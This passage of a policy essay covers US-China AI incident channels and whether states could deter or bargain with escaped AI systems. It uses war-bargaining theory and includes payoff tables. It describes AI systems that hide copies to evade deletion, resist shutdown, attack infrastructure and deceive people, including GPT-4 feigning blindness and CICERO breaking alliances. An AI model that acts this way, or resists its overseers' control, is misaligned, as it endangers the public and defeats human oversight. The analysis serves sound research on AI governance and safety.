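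Researchers have suggested how to make the new channel last. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow agenda, modelled on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. But China cancelled those talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary channel that both sides would use routinely and that would give neither an advantage.

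A voluntary warning channel suits a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to do the same. The channel cannot remove the temptation to cheat in a prisoner's dilemma, but it can reduce the doubts that create such a dilemma. Accurate alerts about small incidents would give each side a record by which to judge the other. A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is also more convincing than an explanation afterwards.

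Other arrangements include more countries. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires its parties to keep a contact available day and night to help with criminal investigations, but China and Russia have not joined. Since 2024, a UN directory has listed diplomatic and technical contacts for cyber incidents. National computer emergency teams also exchange technical warnings, mostly by habit rather than obligation.

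| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear understanding, November 2024 | United States and China | Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | United States and China | More talks |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | Setting up the channel, with no public rules on when to use it |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States and China, by Bessent's account | Human involvement in major military operations |
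| Budapest Convention contacts | The convention's parties | Round-the-clock help with criminal investigations |
| UN directory of cyber contacts | States that choose to join | Naming a contact, with no duty to help |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Mostly US allies and partners; it began in 2024 without China | Joint work on testing, with no emergency duties |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Nothing yet |

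The Manchester Compact is Britain's plan for its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain is also offering other countries help from its AI Security Institute, which would be useful to governments that could not find a hostile program in their own data centers.

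These aims mostly concern what developers do before a system escapes. None would oblige a state to share its logs or disconnect a server afterwards, so even a successful compact would leave much of the problem between rivals unsolved. Britain could add such a duty during the negotiations, but Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs the support of both the United States and China. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could start by agreeing on which incidents require one government to call the other.

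## Could states deter or bargain with an AI system?

Even if rival states cooperated fully, they might be unable to delete every copy of an AI system that nobody controls. They would then have to keep fighting it, tolerate it or come to terms with it. No state has tried to bargain with an AI system, so most of the answer has to come from scholars of war, who have a well-developed theory of when hostile parties settle and when they fight.

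### Why settling usually beats fighting

Wars destroy things that both sides want. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, therefore asked why the two sides do not avoid fighting by agreeing beforehand on a division that reflects their chances of winning. According to Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, widely used textbooks have replaced an older view, in which states simply seek victory, with this view of war as a failure of bargaining.

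In Fearon's model, two sides divide something worth 1. Suppose a state and an AI system both want a pool of computing power. If they fought, the state would win all of it with probability *p*, but whoever won, the state would lose *c*₁ from the fighting and the AI system would lose *c*₂. The state can expect *p* − *c*₁ from fighting, so it prefers any deal that gives it a larger share. The AI system can expect 1 − *p* − *c*₂, so it prefers any deal in which the state's share is below *p* + *c*₂. Both sides therefore prefer any deal that gives the state between *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂, and this range always exists because both lose something by fighting.

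If the state has a 0.7 chance of winning, and fighting would cause losses of 0.1 for the state and 0.15 for the AI system, the state can expect 0.6 from fighting and the AI system 0.15. Both should prefer any deal that gives the state between 0.6 and 0.85. If they settle on 0.75, the state gets 0.15 more than it could expect from fighting, and the AI system 0.10 more.

This result depends on some assumptions. The disputed thing must be divisible. Fearon thinks this is rarely a real obstacle, because the parties can add payments or take turns, and he mentions Mafia bosses who shared out construction contracts by lottery. The parties must also not prefer a gamble to a certain outcome worth the same on average. Fearon considers that reasonable for national leaders, who usually want to keep what they have, but it may not hold for an AI system. A system trying to pass a test might gain nothing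 from half the computing power it needs, and would then prefer a small chance of getting all of it.

### Why bargains with AI systems may fail

Fearon found two main reasons why rational parties fight anyway. Each side may know things the other does not and have a reason to mislead it, or the two may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that both problems would be unusually severe between people and AI systems of roughly human ability whose goals conflict with ours. He adds that the two sides would struggle to keep a war limited once it started. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative and are not his.

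The first problem is that states and AI systems may lack the information to agree on each side's chance of winning a war. Goldstein points out that a score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of winning, and that there are no past wars between people and AI systems to learn from. Training also produces strategies that no engineer designed. The two sides could still agree on the odds if both found them equally hard to judge, but he expects them to analyze evidence differently. Many people may also assume that AI systems will always be docile.

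Suppose the state puts its chance of winning at 0.9 and the AI system puts the state's chance at 0.6. With the same costs as before, the state will demand at least 0.8 and the AI system will concede at most 0.75, so no deal satisfies both. In general, bargaining fails when each side is too optimistic about itself and the two estimates differ by more than the combined costs of fighting, which are 0.25 here.

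Telling the other side the truth about one's strength may not correct its misjudgment. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Fearon notes that Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because they would not have believed a boast and explaining the plan of attack would have helped them defeat it. A government that explained how it finds an AI system's copies would likewise help the system hide them. The system could prove its strength by revealing a software flaw, but engineers would then fix the flaw.

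A second problem arises if the AI system is growing stronger. For example, suppose the two sides divide a pool worth 1 this year and another next year, while the state's chance of winning a war falls from 0.7 to 0.2. Next year the AI system could hold the state to what it would get by fighting, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 after subtracting the damage from war. Even if the AI system gives up everything this year, peace guarantees the state only 1.1. A decisive war now would decide who gets both pools. The state could expect 2 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 1.2 from it if the damage lasted both years, or 1.3 if the damage lasted only one, so it would attack in either case.

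Both sides could do better than this with a deal that gave the state 0.7 each year. The deal would be worth 1.4 to the state and 0.6 to the AI system, which could expect only 0.3 from a war now. But next year the AI system could expect 0.65 from fighting and 0.3 from keeping the deal, so the state has no reason to believe the AI system's promise to keep it. In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, even if it does not expect to be attacked. Powell (2006) likewise found that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down.

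Goldstein expects such shifts in power because developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems may help improve AI systems. Some of the terms being negotiated would also shift power, such as whether an AI system may improve itself or must accept an off-switch. Stalin created a similar problem in 1939 when he demanded some small islands from Finland. The Finns feared that he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

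Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on these issues, but Fearon's work suggests one. He found that this kind of problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession greatly changes the odds of winning. The system could start with a smaller concession, such as an off-switch that covered a tenth of its servers. The two sides could then extend it gradually, provided the state could verify which servers the system was using.

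Surprise attacks would make any deal harder to keep. An AI system that knows engineers are coming can copy itself elsewhere, so a government has a strong reason to strike without warning. Suppose the state's chance of winning is 0.85 if it strikes first and 0.55 if the AI system does. If the state will refrain from attacking only for a share of at least 0.75, and the AI system only if the state's share is at most 0.70, no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that this problem often causes wars between states by itself, since states with the same weapons have usually lived at peace for years, but a state facing an AI system has no such history to reassure it.

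Goldstein's third problem concerns limits on fighting. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that people can coordinate without talking if one option stands out. When asked to pick the same positive number as a stranger, most people choose 1. Armies similarly stop at a river or a border, or refrain from using gas, because each expects the other to recognize the same limit. Goldstein argues that these focal points work best when both sides have something similar to lose. A state can spare enemy civilians in the hope that the enemy will spare its own, but an AI system may have no civilians, cities or borders of its own, and its servers may be inside human cities.

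This is a good objection to relying on the old limits, though language models learn from human writing which limits people treat as special. An AI system could predict that attacking a hospital would provoke a harsher response than attacking a bank. But the state could not offer to spare the system's hospitals in return, because it has none.

### What deterrence would require

Deterrence means discouraging an action by threatening to punish it. To deter an AI system, a state would have to threaten something the system values, and the system would have to notice the threat and believe it. The system must also expect to be treated better if it doesn't take the action.

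Officials cannot assume that an AI system will notice a threat. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worried about a check on their records that OpenAI had never set up, and a system that makes that mistake can presumably also miss a real threat. A minister's speech might never reach a copy of the system that reads only payment records. The state would need to put its warning where the system will read it, and perhaps close one small account first to show that it is serious.

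Deterring an AI system by threatening to destroy its copies is difficult because the system may care only that at least one copy survives. If a government has a 90% chance of finding each of 20 copies, and these chances are independent, it has only a 12% chance of finding them all. The threat is more useful if the system needs many copies to pursue its goal, because losing even half of them would then set back that goal.

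A threat of shutdown is also weak if the system expects to be shut down anyway. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that under present law an AI system whose goals differ from its owner's can already expect the owner to turn it off or retrain it. Suppose a system expects a 90% chance of deletion if it behaves and 100% if it attacks. Attacking raises its risk by only 10 percentage points. If the state could credibly cut the risk for a well-behaved system to 30%, attacking would raise it by 70 points, although the punishment would be the same.

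A government could make that promise more easily by agreeing to store an inactive copy of any system that surrendered, instead of erasing it. This would appeal to a system that valued the chance of running again, but would offer little to one that needed to act within the week.

Money and computing power look like the most promising things to threaten, because a system needs them for almost any goal. A state can also take them in small amounts and give them back, so that the penalty fits the offense. Such threats work best when the state knows where the system keeps its money and which providers it pays. They would work badly against a system that runs on stolen computing power. The state would also need private companies to help it carry out a threat or keep its side of a deal.

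### Goldstein's remedies

To reduce disagreements about who would win, Goldstein recommends better tests of the abilities that matter in a conflict, more research into how AI models work, and war games. He also suggests designing AI systems to analyze evidence as people do. To address power shifts, he would limit how fast AI capabilities grow and how far AI systems can improve one another. In the two-year example, peace would be as good as war for the state if its chance of winning never fell below 0.3, so a limit could help without stopping progress altogether.

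His proposals for creating focal points are more speculative. One comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who suggested in 1955 that nuclear powers publish "price lists" for attacks. A government could announce that if an AI system attacked a particular city, it would destroy a particular cluster of computers. The government would need to know which computers matter to the AI system, and a system in hiding would not reveal them.

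Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems a physical state, perhaps in Antarctica, so that the two sides would have a border to negotiate over. Concentrating the systems in one place would make them easier to watch and attack, which would appeal to governments but also give the systems a reason to keep copies elsewhere.

Another proposal is for existing countries to grant AI systems citizenship, with some political and legal rights, in the hope that they would identify with a country instead of forming their own government. Alternatively, an AI state could be a democracy, since many scholars have found that democracies almost never fight each other. That research is about human voters, however, and an AI system that could copy itself might be able to manufacture a majority. Goldstein is more cautious in his paper with Salib, where they make no strong prediction about whether political rights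 for AI systems would make people safer.

Goldstein also recommends building AI systems with varied designs, so that they have difficulty acting together. This would make a large war less likely, but it would also make a settlement harder, because a state needs one system's promise to bind the others.

### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems legal rights for the sake of human safety, whether or not those systems are conscious. They start with a game in which people and an AI system can each attack the other or leave it alone, where an attack by people includes shutting the system down or retraining it.

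| | People attack | People leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI system attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI system leaves people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The conflict between people and an AI system is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000. One apparent solution is to give the AI system a right not to be deleted. In one version, people may still make it work for them, but if it obeys, it gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI system would get only 1,000 from rebelling, so it does better by obeying, and both sides are better off than in a war.

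That solution is fragile. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to share, because the AI system would need more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the system alone. Whatever the right gives the AI system comes at people's expense, so the system would also have good reason to expect people to take the right back, especially if they saw the system growing stronger.

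Salib and Goldstein therefore favor giving AI systems the right to make contracts, which benefit both sides. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time. It would also need the right to own property, so that it could keep what it received, and the right to sue people who damaged that property. A court could enforce thousands of these small bargains, though it could not enforce a promise by either side not to destroy the other, because a successful attacker could destroy the court too. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

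This calculation assumes that both sides value future trades as much as present ones. Salib and Goldstein write that dropping this assumption would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but that is too optimistic. If each trade is worth slightly less than the one before, the total has an upper limit, and it exceeds 5,000 only if each trade keeps at least 99.94% of the previous one's value. The two sides could discount the future by almost 20% a year and still prefer peace if they traded daily, but by only about 0.7% if they traded monthly. An AI system that expected its owner to replace it soon would place little value on next year's trades.

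Even when trade is valuable enough, it does not guarantee peace. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which both sides do best by cooperating but each will cooperate only if it trusts the other to do the same. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting the AI system legal rights would help by showing it that people intended to trade.

People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could, even if AI systems became better than people at every task. An AI system might pay people to maintain its data centers because it had more valuable uses for its own time. Salib and Goldstein accept that such trade would fail if, for example, energy were scarce and the energy needed to keep people alive were worth more to the system than their work.

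They would refuse AI systems some rights that people have. Letting the systems improve themselves could suddenly change the balance of power, and letting them copy themselves freely could leave people vastly outnumbered. Broad privacy rights would make it harder to judge what the systems could do, which is one of the information problems that can lead to war.

The proposal relies on the courts of one country, but an uncontrolled AI system may operate in several. One government could seize money that another had promised to protect. Still, a country that offered reliable property rights might persuade AI systems to keep their money there, where its courts could seize it as a penalty. Other countries might then compete for the business by making fewer checks, as some already do when registering ships.

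### Can an AI system be trusted with a deal?

An AI system can do great harm without being able to bargain. If a fault made thousands of copies repeat the same attack, offering them terms would have no effect. Goldstein argues that AI systems would not need a government to fight a war, because identical agents could act together, and so could different agents organized as a union or company. That may be enough for a war, but a settlement also needs someone who can accept it and make the others comply. Officials could make a small offer and see whether the system's behavior changes. If it does not, they should treat the system as malware, however clever its attacks are.

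A system that can bargain may also lie. Salib and Goldstein describe a safety test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a hired worker would help it pass a check meant to block bots. They also cite CICERO, Meta's program for playing the strategy game Diplomacy, which formed alliances with people and then broke them. States also deceive one another, but they still make agreements when they can check the results. A state should therefore refuse to trade anything for a claim it cannot verify, such as "we have deleted our copies in your country". It could more safely trade for a software flaw that its engineers can test, although the system might hand over one it no longer needs.

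The most serious objection is that any concession could strengthen the system. Computing power given in return for peace this month could help it win a war next year. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could have this effect if an AI system used them to become so powerful that it would lose little by going to war and gain nothing from trade. They would attach duties to the rights. For example, the system could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve itself without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the system gain power, even if it had not yet harmed anyone.

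They also argue that granting rights would not make conflict more likely, because conflict is practically certain without them. But that certainty comes from the payoffs they chose, and they acknowledge that other games are possible. If the game is initially a stag hunt, people and AI systems could live in peace without such rights, and giving the systems more resources might make things worse. The duties would also be hard to enforce against a system whose copies nobody can find. The proposal is therefore much better suited to registered and supervised AI systems than to ones that have already escaped.

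### The comparison with terrorists

Many governments say they will not make concessions to terrorists. They usually argue that a payment funds the next attack and encourages others to try. Fearon describes a similar concern among states. If settling one dispute would suggest to others that a government is reluctant to fight, its leaders may choose an expensive war instead. Some scholars explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way.

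Paying an AI system to stop an attack could also encourage more attacks. Criminals might release an AI system hoping to collect a similar payment. Other AI systems could learn of the deal from the news, and developers might later train new models on reports of it. However, refusing to pay deters only those who attack for payment. It would not deter a system that shuts down a substation only to protect its servers.

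A complete ban on concessions would also remove the reward for restraint that deterrence needs. Governments could keep that reward by making an offer before any attack. For example, they could promise to store an inactive copy of any uncontrolled system that identified itself and stopped before doing harm, and withdraw the offer from any system that attacked first.

Talking is less risky than making concessions. Governments that publicly reject concessions have still negotiated with armed groups, as the United States did with the Taliban. A government could announce that it will never give an uncontrolled AI system money, computing power or network access, but still let officials exchange messages with it and agree to pause the deletion of its copies. A pause gives the system time to make more copies, so officials should keep it short and end it if new ones appear.
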